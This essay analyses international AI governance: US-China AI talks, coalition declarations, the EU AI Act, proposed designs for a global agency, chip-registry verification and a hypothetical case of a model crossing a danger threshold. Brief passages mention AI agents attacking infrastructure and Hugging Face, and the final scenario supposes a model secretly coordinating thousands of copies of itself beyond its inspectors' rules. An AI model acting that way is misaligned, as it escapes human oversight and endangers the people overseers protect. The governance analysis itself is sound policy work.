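The United States has been building its own coalition for a different purpose. On 15 November it signed the San Francisco Declaration with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The declaration came out of Pax Silica, an initiative the United States had started 11 months earlier. A News reports that the signatories aim to protect the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI and to reduce excessive dependence on particular suppliers, presumably Chinese ones above all. They agreed to form working groups, and the United States expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign the following week.

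Five of the nine partners had also signed either the September appeal or the Paris Declaration, so governments evidently don't see these groups as alternatives. But the September appeal was an attempt to solve an incentive problem, while the San Francisco Declaration is part of a contest for power and succeeds to the extent that its members stay ahead of everyone else. A government that belongs to both may at some point have to choose between them, for instance if a safety agreement required sharing information about chips with China.

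### Binding rules in Europe

Two European organisations have gone beyond voluntary texts. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 members, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day. The treaty exempts national defence and gives states wide choice over how they apply it to private companies. More than a year later, it had not taken effect because too few signatories had ratified it.

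The European Union's AI Act is much stronger. Since August 2025, developers that offer the most capable general-purpose models in the EU have had to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a violator up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The Act took just over three years to go from proposal to law.

The Act is the best example so far of an international body binding frontier developers, including American ones. But the EU is a poor example of a committee-based body. Its member governments can outvote each other, they legislate together with an elected parliament, and the Commission enforces the result. These governments also spent decades building the EU's institutions before needing them for AI. The Act reaches foreign companies because they want European customers, so it has little power over a model that its developer never offers in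 Europe.

### Washington and Beijing

President Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI stands for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI.) Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that, after meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said both leaders want regulations. The two positions are compatible if he means that each country should regulate its own companies.

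China wants international AI institutions. It published a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, possibly headquartered in Shanghai. These proposals don't show that China would accept more restraint than the United States. A country that is behind in frontier models but on good terms with many developing states has good reasons to prefer a universal forum, and the leading country has good reasons to avoid one. If China took the lead, the two governments might well switch positions.

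American and Chinese officials held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, and no second round followed under the Biden administration. They resumed talks in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two countries announced a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents.

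Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking* that the visit ended without a formal AI agreement. Instead, each government issued its own statement on the outcome. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which match closely except that only the American one uses the term "super intelligence". Both governments promised another exchange by the end of November.

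The channel could be valuable in a crisis like the one RAND's participants faced. If AI agents got into Chinese infrastructure from an American company's servers, Beijing would need to know quickly whether Washington had ordered the intrusion. But the announcement left out most of what the channel needs to work. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an incident and who would answer at each end. A stolen model, a hacked power station and a market crash would involve different officials, and a message to the wrong one could take hours to reach someone who could reply.

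### What happened in Shenzhen

The planned meeting of Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, took place in Shenzhen on 19 November and lasted a little over an hour. The Korea Times' *Takeaways from the historic summit between Trump, Xi and Putin* (2026) reports that their declaration covered UN reform, oil supplies, nuclear risks and the immunity of state officials from prosecution. AI was not among the reported topics. Deals between great powers can unnerve smaller countries even when they achieve little. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that this meeting did so, because smaller countries feared that the three would divide the world into spheres of influence.

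Trump and Xi did discuss AI in a separate meeting that day. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military actions autonomously. He considered this one of the main achievements of the trip.

VOA points out that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. The Chinese account mentions keeping AI under human control but does not mention limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Volny. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has publicly explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored. The two governments would first have to decide what counts as a "major" action, and whether a commander who approves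 a whole operation counts as involved in each strike.

In November 2024 Xi and President Biden made a narrower agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. The new understanding is much broader but less binding, because either side can later say it remembers the conversation differently. Verification would be hard in any case, since an inspector can't tell by looking at a drone whether a person will approve its next strike.

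The rivalry continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, also in The Straits Times, reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Neither government stopped talking about AI safety as a result. In repeated-game terms, both care a great deal about relative gains, but not so much that no deal is possible, at least while the deals don't require them to give anything up.

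The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri (2026) suggested in Caixin that it should discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Neither government appears to have published any outcome by early December. A separate military memorandum on preventing accidents was also moving slowly, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (The Korea Times, 2026). Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year.

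Ten weeks without a working channel is not long by historical standards. Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis showed them why they needed it.

### Whether smaller forums have done better

| Forum | Whom it can bind | Most concrete result by early December 2026 | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Nobody | One report and a brief on AI agents | 21 months from the Compact to the first report |
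| Seoul summit | Nobody; companies made voluntary promises | About a dozen published safety policies | Under a year |
| Network of testing institutes | Nobody | Three joint testing exercises | 14 months from the agreement in Seoul |
| Paris Declaration | Nobody | Promises on disclosure and shutdown | Seven weeks after the September appeal |
| San Francisco Declaration | Nobody | Plans for working groups | 11 months after Pax Silica began |
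| US-China dialogue | Nobody without both governments' consent | Agreement to set up an incident channel | Announced within weeks of the first talks; no sign yet that it works |
| European Union | Member states, and companies that sell there | Legal duties with fines | Just over three years |

Universal forums have so far produced assessments, declarations and a voluntary technical standard. Smaller forums have also produced mostly declarations, but they account for the company policies, the joint tests and the only binding rules in force for frontier developers. On this evidence, smaller forums have done somewhat better.

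This comparison overstates the advantage of small groups, though. They agree quickly partly because the governments that would have objected are not members. Nine governments agreed on the Paris Declaration in seven weeks, but with the United States and China involved, the same text might have taken years or lost its more specific passages. The forum with only those two members could do the most about frontier AI, but it has produced less in writing than almost any other. The main obstacle to agreement therefore seems to be the leading powers' reluctance, which a smaller group doesn't remove.

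We also shouldn't count each declaration as a separate success or failure. Five of the first nine governments to sign in Paris had already signed the September appeal, and the Paris text cites that appeal, the Seoul commitments and the Security Council meeting as groundwork. If the Security Council meeting helped persuade Japan or Britain to sign in Paris, the larger forum deserves some of the credit for the smaller one's result. It is equally possible that the governments were all only reacting to the same incidents.

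These incidents came closest to testing how the new bodies handle an unprecedented problem. Governments discussed them within about two months, which is quick. But by December they had no global threshold for treating such an event as an emergency, no investigator with a right to the developer's records, and no duty to warn the country under attack. The asteroid groups agreed on their thresholds years before they needed them, but governments have not begun to negotiate equivalent ones for AI.

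Domestic arrangements may soon provide a clearer test than any of the international texts. The Trump administration has a voluntary accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials and the companies agreed on dates for carrying it out. Each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and have minimum internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. The accord does not let the government compel them to do this, and an auditor may be too lenient with the company that hired it. But people will at least be able to see in February whether the companies kept to the schedule, whereas the promises made in Paris have no dates.

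## The case for and against a dedicated global body for advanced AI

A permanent global body could set deadlines for promises like those made in Paris and check whether governments and companies keep them, but its proponents often have different organisations in mind. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new institutions and sorts them into seven types. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) works out four designs in more detail. Most proposals don't specify a voting rule, so the table gives the rule used by the institution each design imitates.

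| Design | Members | Powers | Model institution | How the model institution decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment | All states, which nominate experts | Publishes findings without prescribing policy | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Consensus, line by line for its summaries |
| Standards and inspection | All states, or a coalition at first | Sets safety standards, inspects and reports | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Board votes, mostly by simple majority |
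| Joint research | Willing states and developers | Runs shared laboratories and computers | CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory | Member states vote, mostly by simple majority |
| Controlled access | States that accept safety rules | Supplies models or computing power | The IAEA's nuclear fuel bank | Director general applies criteria the board set in advance |
| Emergency response | All states | Issues alerts and coordinates the response | World Health Organization | Director-General decides after consulting experts |
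| Treaty limiting development | At least the United States and China | Caps training, and may run the only permitted laboratory | The Baruch Plan's authority, which never came into being | No veto over penalties |

In Ho and colleagues' scheme, common safety standards make development safer but do nothing about rivalry between states. Monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips could help with rivalry, but states are likely to resist those powers most. The designs easiest for governments to create would therefore do the least about rivalry.

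The easier designs have problems too. A scientific panel on the risks of advanced AI would have much less research to draw on than the climate panel, whose latest assessment involved 234 scientists from 66 states and about 14,000 papers. A joint laboratory might take safety researchers away from the companies whose models most need them. A body that shares powerful models could spread their dangerous uses, because the same model can often do both harmless and harmful work.

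In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) make a proposal that falls in the middle of the table. They want an agency that gathers evidence, supports common standards for testing and incident reports, and helps governments regulate, but does not license every model. They were replying to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had suggested a forum led by the United States and had not mentioned the United Nations.

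In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) go much further and propose that states be able to stop any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. States would do this through export controls, licences and limits built into the chips. The authors accept that some of this hardware isn't ready.

### Shared risks and the cost of going first

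A dangerous model can harm people far from where its developer trained it. Ho and colleagues add that national rules may fail even at home, because people there can use foreign models.

Restraint is also an incentive problem, because a country that restrains its developers first loses business and influence to its rivals.

This is a good argument for an agreement, but a weaker one for an organisation. Two countries can sign a treaty and monitor each other's compliance, and some treaties work without a permanent body. An organisation becomes useful when the parties can't check compliance themselves, when the rules need frequent updating, or when many other countries could undercut the deal. Frontier AI probably meets the first two conditions already. It will meet the third if more countries become able to train the most capable models.

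Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, replies that the United States needs little from other countries here. American companies build most frontier models, so Washington could mostly use domestic law to change how they build them. He is right about problems that the United States would want to fix whatever China did. But when the danger comes from both countries, each hesitates to use domestic law because its rival might not follow.

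### One agency or several bodies

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, name four standards bodies already working on AI and warn that companies can choose the one whose standards they prefer. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, expect several linked institutions rather than one, but accept that this can leave gaps, duplicate work and let dissatisfied states set up rival bodies.

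A single agency would avoid much of this, but its founders' mistakes would bind every member. Suppose they define a dangerous model by the size of its training run, and models with smaller training runs later become dangerous too. Under a consensus rule, any member whose companies build those smaller models can block a new definition. With several bodies, one might correct the mistake and the others could copy the correction.

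Roberts and colleagues also doubt that AI is a single problem. For instance, all the G20 governments have endorsed fairness as a principle for AI, but the European Union took this as a reason to restrict facial recognition, while China permits systems that recognise ethnicity. An agency responsible for everything from facial recognition to autonomous weapons would need extraordinary powers, and its members would disagree about most of its work.

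That objection is strong against an agency for AI in general, but much weaker against one that deals only with the most severe risks from frontier models. Washington and Beijing could agree that a model should not help anyone make nerve agents even if they disagree about facial recognition. But a narrow mandate may not stay narrow. Ho and colleagues observe that models that were at the frontier a year ago are now widely available. If some of them are dangerous, the agency would have to either ignore them or supervise a growing number of models and users.

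### Why the leading powers might stay out

Leicht's main argument is about incentives. The United States has no AI regulation it wants other countries to copy, and it is reluctant to make concessions to allies for modest benefits. It would also distrust a process led by China. Middle powers have little to offer either country, and their proposals can look like attempts to catch up. Governments also disagree about how important AI is, so some would send senior negotiators and others would barely prepare.

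Chatham House, a research institute in London, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry through a treaty, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models and training methods. It expects lasting governance only when a crisis makes inaction clearly worse than cooperation. The talks between the two governments since September 2026 have been consistent with this view so far.

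Supporters of an agency have suggested ways to change these incentives. Ho and colleagues propose that members could refuse AI products from countries the agency has not certified, much as states can keep out airlines from countries that fail international safety standards. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes letting only countries with certified regulation import the most advanced chips.

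These incentives would probably work on most countries, but not on the two that matter most. The United States doesn't need another country's permission to buy chips that American companies design. China already faces American export controls, so the threat of losing access is weaker, though an offer to relax those controls might be attractive.

A share of the benefits could persuade a country with little chance of leading in AI to stop racing. The Institute for Law & AI describes an argument by Stafford and Trager that a clear leader and a country far behind can both gain from such a bargain. Suppose leadership is worth 100 and the leader offers 20 to any country that stops racing. A country with a 5% chance of winning should accept, since racing is worth at most 5 to it, but one with a 40% chance should refuse. On these numbers, sharing could keep a third or fourth competitor out of the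 race, but it would not stop a close contest between the first two.

The United States and China may have a better reason to join if the body restrains others. Neither wants criminals or terrorists to obtain a model that can design a pathogen or disable a power grid. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty for a similar reason. An AI body could therefore start with rules against the theft and careless release of dangerous models. Such rules would be useful, but they would not slow a race between Washington and Beijing.

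### Checking an agreement by counting chips

The experts also disagree about whether anyone could verify a limit on AI. Roberts and colleagues argue that AI lacks the physical bottlenecks that make nuclear material controllable. Belfield argues the reverse for frontier models. By his count, each nuclear-related good that supplier states control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the advanced chip supply chain have only one to three companies. Both have a point, because anyone can copy a finished model's file, but training a new frontier model takes a huge number of scarce chips.

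Under Belfield's monitoring scheme, each advanced chip would get a unique number at the factory, and a registry would record who owned it. Auditors would check at random that chips were at their registered locations. Large data centres would report how they used their chips, and auditors could test these reports by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be working on an undeclared training run. The auditor would learn whether the chip was busy, but nothing about the work it was doing. Inspectors would then visit to look for tampering.

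A rough estimate shows how much this could achieve. Several governments have used 10²⁶ calculations as a threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ calculations a second, running at 40% of that in practice, would do about 3 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a secret run of 10²⁶ would need about 32,000 chips for three months.

In a country with 3.2 million registered chips, those 32,000 are 1% of the total. An auditor who checks 300 chips at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one diverted chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The sample can be this small because the result depends on the share of chips diverted, and hardly at all on the total number. Monthly audits would probably catch the run before it finished, which is fast enough for most of the rivals in the repeated game.

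But a random sample of registered chips can't reveal chips that a country never registered, which is the problem the IAEA had in Iraq. Chip factories would be hard to hide, but a country could smuggle chips or understate what its own factories produced.

Better algorithms would gradually make secret training runs harder to detect by counting chips. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls about tenfold every two years. If the number of chips needed falls as quickly, a secret run that takes 32,000 chips today will take 3,200 in two years and 320 in four. Counting chips could therefore help for a while, but an agreement that relied on it alone would become steadily less reliable.

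Chip audits would also miss dangers that arise after training. Someone who steals a finished model can run it on far fewer chips than its developer used to train it. A chip registry also would not have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face. To address these risks, inspectors would have to examine the developer's security and safety tests, which is much more intrusive than auditing chips.

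Leicht accepts that researchers have made real technical progress on verification, but argues that governments this suspicious of each other will not trust the methods. Even the size of a model or the amount of computing behind it can be a strategic secret. Hatz describes Ding's study of American cooperation with Russia and China on nuclear safety. Ding found that sharing complex safety technology required a great deal of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information.

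The Institute for Law & AI describes a less intrusive option, proposed by Trager and colleagues. National regulators would inspect their own companies, and the international body would certify the regulators. This protects company secrets from foreign inspectors. But it works badly if the government itself wants to cheat, which is what a rival would worry about.

### Capture and concentrated power

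An agency might end up serving the companies it was meant to supervise. Roberts and colleagues think this risk is higher than it was for the IAEA, because AI companies have a larger commercial interest in the rules. Regulators also depend on these companies for information. In 2023 the British government promised its AI safety institute £100 million over two years, and Chatham House estimates that the largest AI companies each spend more than that in a week.

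The opposite danger is an agency with too much power. The most ambitious version of the treaty in the table would ban large training runs everywhere except in one international laboratory. Whoever controlled that laboratory would have the most capable AI in the world and no competitors. Its staff would also have to guard the models, since a single theft could give a criminal group a model that no government outside the project had. The Institute for Law & AI cites critics who fear that centralised control would favour today's leading companies and damage liberal societies.

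The proposals include some protections. Gutierrez, for example, suggests that a body adopt decisions by supermajority and that an arbitration board hear complaints from developers and member states. An agency that can only inspect and report is also much less worth capturing than one that runs its own models.

Leaving AI to existing institutions doesn't avoid concentrated power, because a few companies and two governments already make most of the important decisions. A monopoly laboratory would increase that concentration, while an inspectorate might reduce it by telling everyone else what those companies had built. The risk of concentrated power is therefore a good reason to reject a monopoly laboratory, the most ambitious design, but not an agency of the kind Chesterman and Hall propose.

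### A voice for everyone else

Most countries will never train a frontier model, but models trained elsewhere will change their hospitals, schools and labour markets. Chesterman and Hall think this entitles every country to a say, and they see giving them one as the UN's great advantage. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), whose contributors were mostly Chinese institutions, also argues for a system centred on the UN. China has its own reasons to prefer that forum, but this doesn't make the fairness argument wrong.

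However, countries that attend meetings may still have little influence. The Institute for Law & AI reports a criticism by Veale and colleagues that AI initiatives often invite poorer countries without giving them the resources to take part properly. A small foreign ministry may have one official for all of digital policy, who could follow a single agency more easily than a dozen separate forums. Roberts and colleagues admit that their preferred system of linked bodies has this disadvantage for poorly funded civil-society groups.

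The agency could also give 193 countries some influence without giving each of them a veto. Regional groups could elect members to a board, as they do at the IAEA, and the agency could publish its evidence. Some countries that don't lead in AI also have more leverage than one would expect from their AI industries. The Netherlands and Japan, for instance, make equipment that advanced chip factories need, so an agreement to track chips would be much weaker without them.

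### Nine doublings in three years

AI models can improve substantially in the years it takes to negotiate a treaty. Recent estimates suggest that the length of the tasks a leading model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need, doubles about every four months. At that rate, it would double nine times during a three-year negotiation, a 512-fold increase. If models could complete 16-hour tasks when the talks began, they would be able to complete 8,192-hour tasks, or about four years of full-time work, when the talks ended.

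Such a long extrapolation is very uncertain. Nobody has tested models on tasks that take people four years, and progress could slow if developers run short of chips, electricity or useful data. Being able to complete longer tasks also doesn't necessarily make a model more dangerous. The next table shows how much longer the tasks would become at different rates.

| Time taken | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
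|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months (a quick revision by an expert panel) | 1.4 times | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 13 months (the founding of the International Energy Agency) | 10 times | 4 times | 2 times |
| 3 years | 512 times | 35 times | 8 times |
| 4 years (the main text of the Pandemic Agreement) | 4,096 times | 116 times | 16 times |

Even at the slowest rate, the length of tasks that models can handle would grow eightfold during a three-year treaty negotiation. A new agency may also need years before it can do much. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the IAEA began in 1957 but adopted its first safeguards document only in 1961. Its review also describes a proposed scientific panel that would publish a full assessment of AI every three years. At a four-month doubling time, each assessment would be nine doublings out of date by the time the next one appeared, so the panel would have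 to rely heavily on the special reports that its supporters also want.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that governments can agree in advance on who tests a model, what result counts as dangerous, and who must act within how many days, without having to predict what future models will do. The asteroid-warning groups took this approach successfully.

How well this would work for AI depends on what the threshold measures. If the computing power needed for a given performance falls tenfold every two years, it falls about 32-fold in three. A fixed limit of 10²⁶ calculations would then miss a model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴, even if it performed as well as one that needed 10²⁶ three years earlier. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that experts should lower the limit whenever a model matches earlier performance with less computing power. The European Commission can already update the thresholds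 in the AI Act without renegotiating the whole law. If an expert panel needs two months for each revision, it can keep up with even a four-month doubling time.

A threshold based on what a model can do would last longer. A model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is dangerous whether its training took 10²⁶ calculations or a tenth of that. But capability tests can be inaccurate, and they cover only dangers that somebody has thought of.

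Leicht has a different worry about speed, which agreed thresholds don't fully resolve. As AI becomes more important, governments may change their minds about what they want from an agreement. His example is the AI Act, which began as technical legislation on consumer markets. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government reopened compromises that their officials had reached, and the law nearly failed. A president may likewise feel free to ignore a threshold that junior diplomats accepted three years earlier.

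So governments are most likely to keep an advance agreement when it requires little sacrifice. They could probably agree now on common tests, contact points and a duty to warn each other. A promise to stop a leading company from releasing its best model is much more likely to break down, because a government will see clearly what it must give up only when the model crosses the agreed threshold.

### Four alternatives to a global body

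An agreement between the United States and China alone could begin with rules to prevent accidents. Scharre and others have proposed such rules for autonomous weapons, modelled on the 1972 agreement that helped American and Soviet warships avoid collisions. These rules suit rivals because neither side gives up any strength by following them, but a deal on training limits would be much harder to reach.

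Some researchers think the rivals could restrain each other without signing anything. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues in which each side would threaten to sabotage the other's data centres to deter it from seizing a decisive lead. This would need no committee, but each side would have to guess how close its rival was to such a lead, and a wrong guess could start a war. Inspections would reduce that risk, so even deterrence might work better with some shared monitoring.

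A club could start without the two leading powers. Chesterman and Hall want committed states, including Britain, France, Singapore, India and Japan, to begin building the agency rather than wait for the United States and China. The members could agree on tests and refuse to buy models that failed them. This would give them leverage over companies that want to sell to customers in their countries, but very little over military systems or models that developers keep for their own use.

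Belfield suggests a different kind of club, in which the United States and its allies pool their frontier training in one project. The project would control much of the world's advanced computing, but China would reasonably see it as an attempt to win the contest. Ho and colleagues say that clubs make decisions more easily but may find it harder to enlist other countries later. Leaving a rival out also makes it harder to learn what the rival is doing.

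Roberts and colleagues prefer to strengthen and connect existing institutions. The OECD could provide economic expertise, testing institutes could compare their methods, and standards bodies could turn the results into rules for companies. If governments deadlocked in one forum, work could continue in another. Roberts and colleagues point to climate policy, which moved towards this approach after the 2009 Copenhagen summit failed to produce a strong global treaty.

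This option is probably the easiest to start and suits the many AI problems that don't involve a race. Klein and Patrick add that it lets governments choose different members for different problems. It is less convincing for severe risks. Roberts and colleagues accept that participants can avoid responsibility or break promises, as some have done on climate. A country that makes only half its promised emissions cuts still helps, but an agreement not to release a dangerous model does little good if one developer breaks it.

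Leicht would prepare for a crisis instead. He expects leaders to act when a disaster or an expensive race changes what they want, as Britain and the United States did when they limited their navies in 1922. Leaders will have little time then, so he wants experts to draft short texts now that can be adopted separately. He also wants experts to make sure that governments which often mediate, such as Switzerland and Qatar, understand the technology. He warns that hurried leaders can make terrible agreements, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

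Chesterman and Hall think that waiting for a crisis would already be a failure. Chesterman had earlier acknowledged in Just Security, a law and policy journal, that his comparison with the IAEA has a weakness, because the agency's founders negotiated after Hiroshima and AI had produced no comparable shock. The disagreement is partly about what the first crisis will be like. Governments can learn from a costly cyberattack and use Leicht's drafts, but after an engineered pandemic or a permanent loss of control, a treaty may come too late to prevent much harm.

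These options overlap more than their supporters sometimes suggest. A small club could keep the draft agreements ready, run exercises, and compare tests through the existing institutes. If the United States and China then wanted a deal, they would not have to invent a way to check compliance. This work would mainly take up diplomats' time, and the main risk is that governments would treat it as a substitute for restraint.

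### A model crosses the threshold

The 12 members of an imaginary body have agreed that a model is dangerous if it can break into a well-defended electricity network without human help in at least 3 of 10 test runs. Developers must not release such a model until they have added safeguards that work. A testing institute in country A reports that a new model from a local company succeeded in 4 of 10 runs. The company says the test was unrealistic and plans to release the model in three weeks. Country B, A's main rival, demands that the company halt the release.

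Suppose first that the body is a committee with a consensus rule. It meets after a week. A's government has told its delegate to accept more tests but not a delay, so the committee can adopt only a text that notes the result and invites the company to test again. The company releases the model on schedule. If A's government had been worried enough to accept a halt, it could have ordered one without the committee. The meeting still helps the other members, who learn of the danger two weeks before the release and can start protecting their networks.

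Now suppose a board decides by weighted vote. A and B have 25 votes each, and the other ten members have 5 each. If a halt needs 60 votes, B and seven of the smaller members can impose it over A's objection. If it needs 80, either A or B can block it alone, since the remaining members have only 75. Both would probably insist on a threshold of 80 before joining. The board would then do better than the committee when a small member objects, but no better when A does.

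The founders could use both figures. If 60 votes are enough to order a second test and full disclosure, A can't stop the others from finding out how dangerous the model is. A can still block the halt, but only after everyone has seen the evidence.

An inspectorate with delegated powers could act without a vote. Its standing instructions might require it to warn all members within a day, send evaluators within three, and suspend the release for 30 days unless the board lifts the suspension with 80 votes. In this case B can keep the suspension in place, because A can't reach 80 votes without B. That gives the inspectors time to repeat the test and the company time to add safeguards. A's own regulator still has to enforce the suspension. If A refuses, the inspectors can report the violation, but other governments must decide whether to stop selling chips to A or close their markets to the model.

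The inspectorate would also make mistakes. Suppose it tests 40 safe models a year and each test has a 5% chance of wrongly finding the model dangerous. It would then suspend an average of two harmless models a year, and A might soon withdraw its support. Requiring two independent tests to agree would reduce this average to one every ten years. But if each test detects a dangerous model 90% of the time, two tests would both detect it only 81% of the time. The founders could therefore impose a short suspension after one positive test and extend it only after a second.

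A harder case would be a model that passes the electricity test but behaves in a way nobody expected, for example by secretly coordinating thousands of copies of itself. The inspectors' instructions don't cover this, so the inspectors can't suspend the release. The committee and the board can discuss any danger, but A can block a halt in either. The founders might therefore let the inspectorate suspend a release for one week over a danger its instructions don't cover. That would give the board time to meet, and A might accept it because the suspension would end automatically unless the board voted to extend it.
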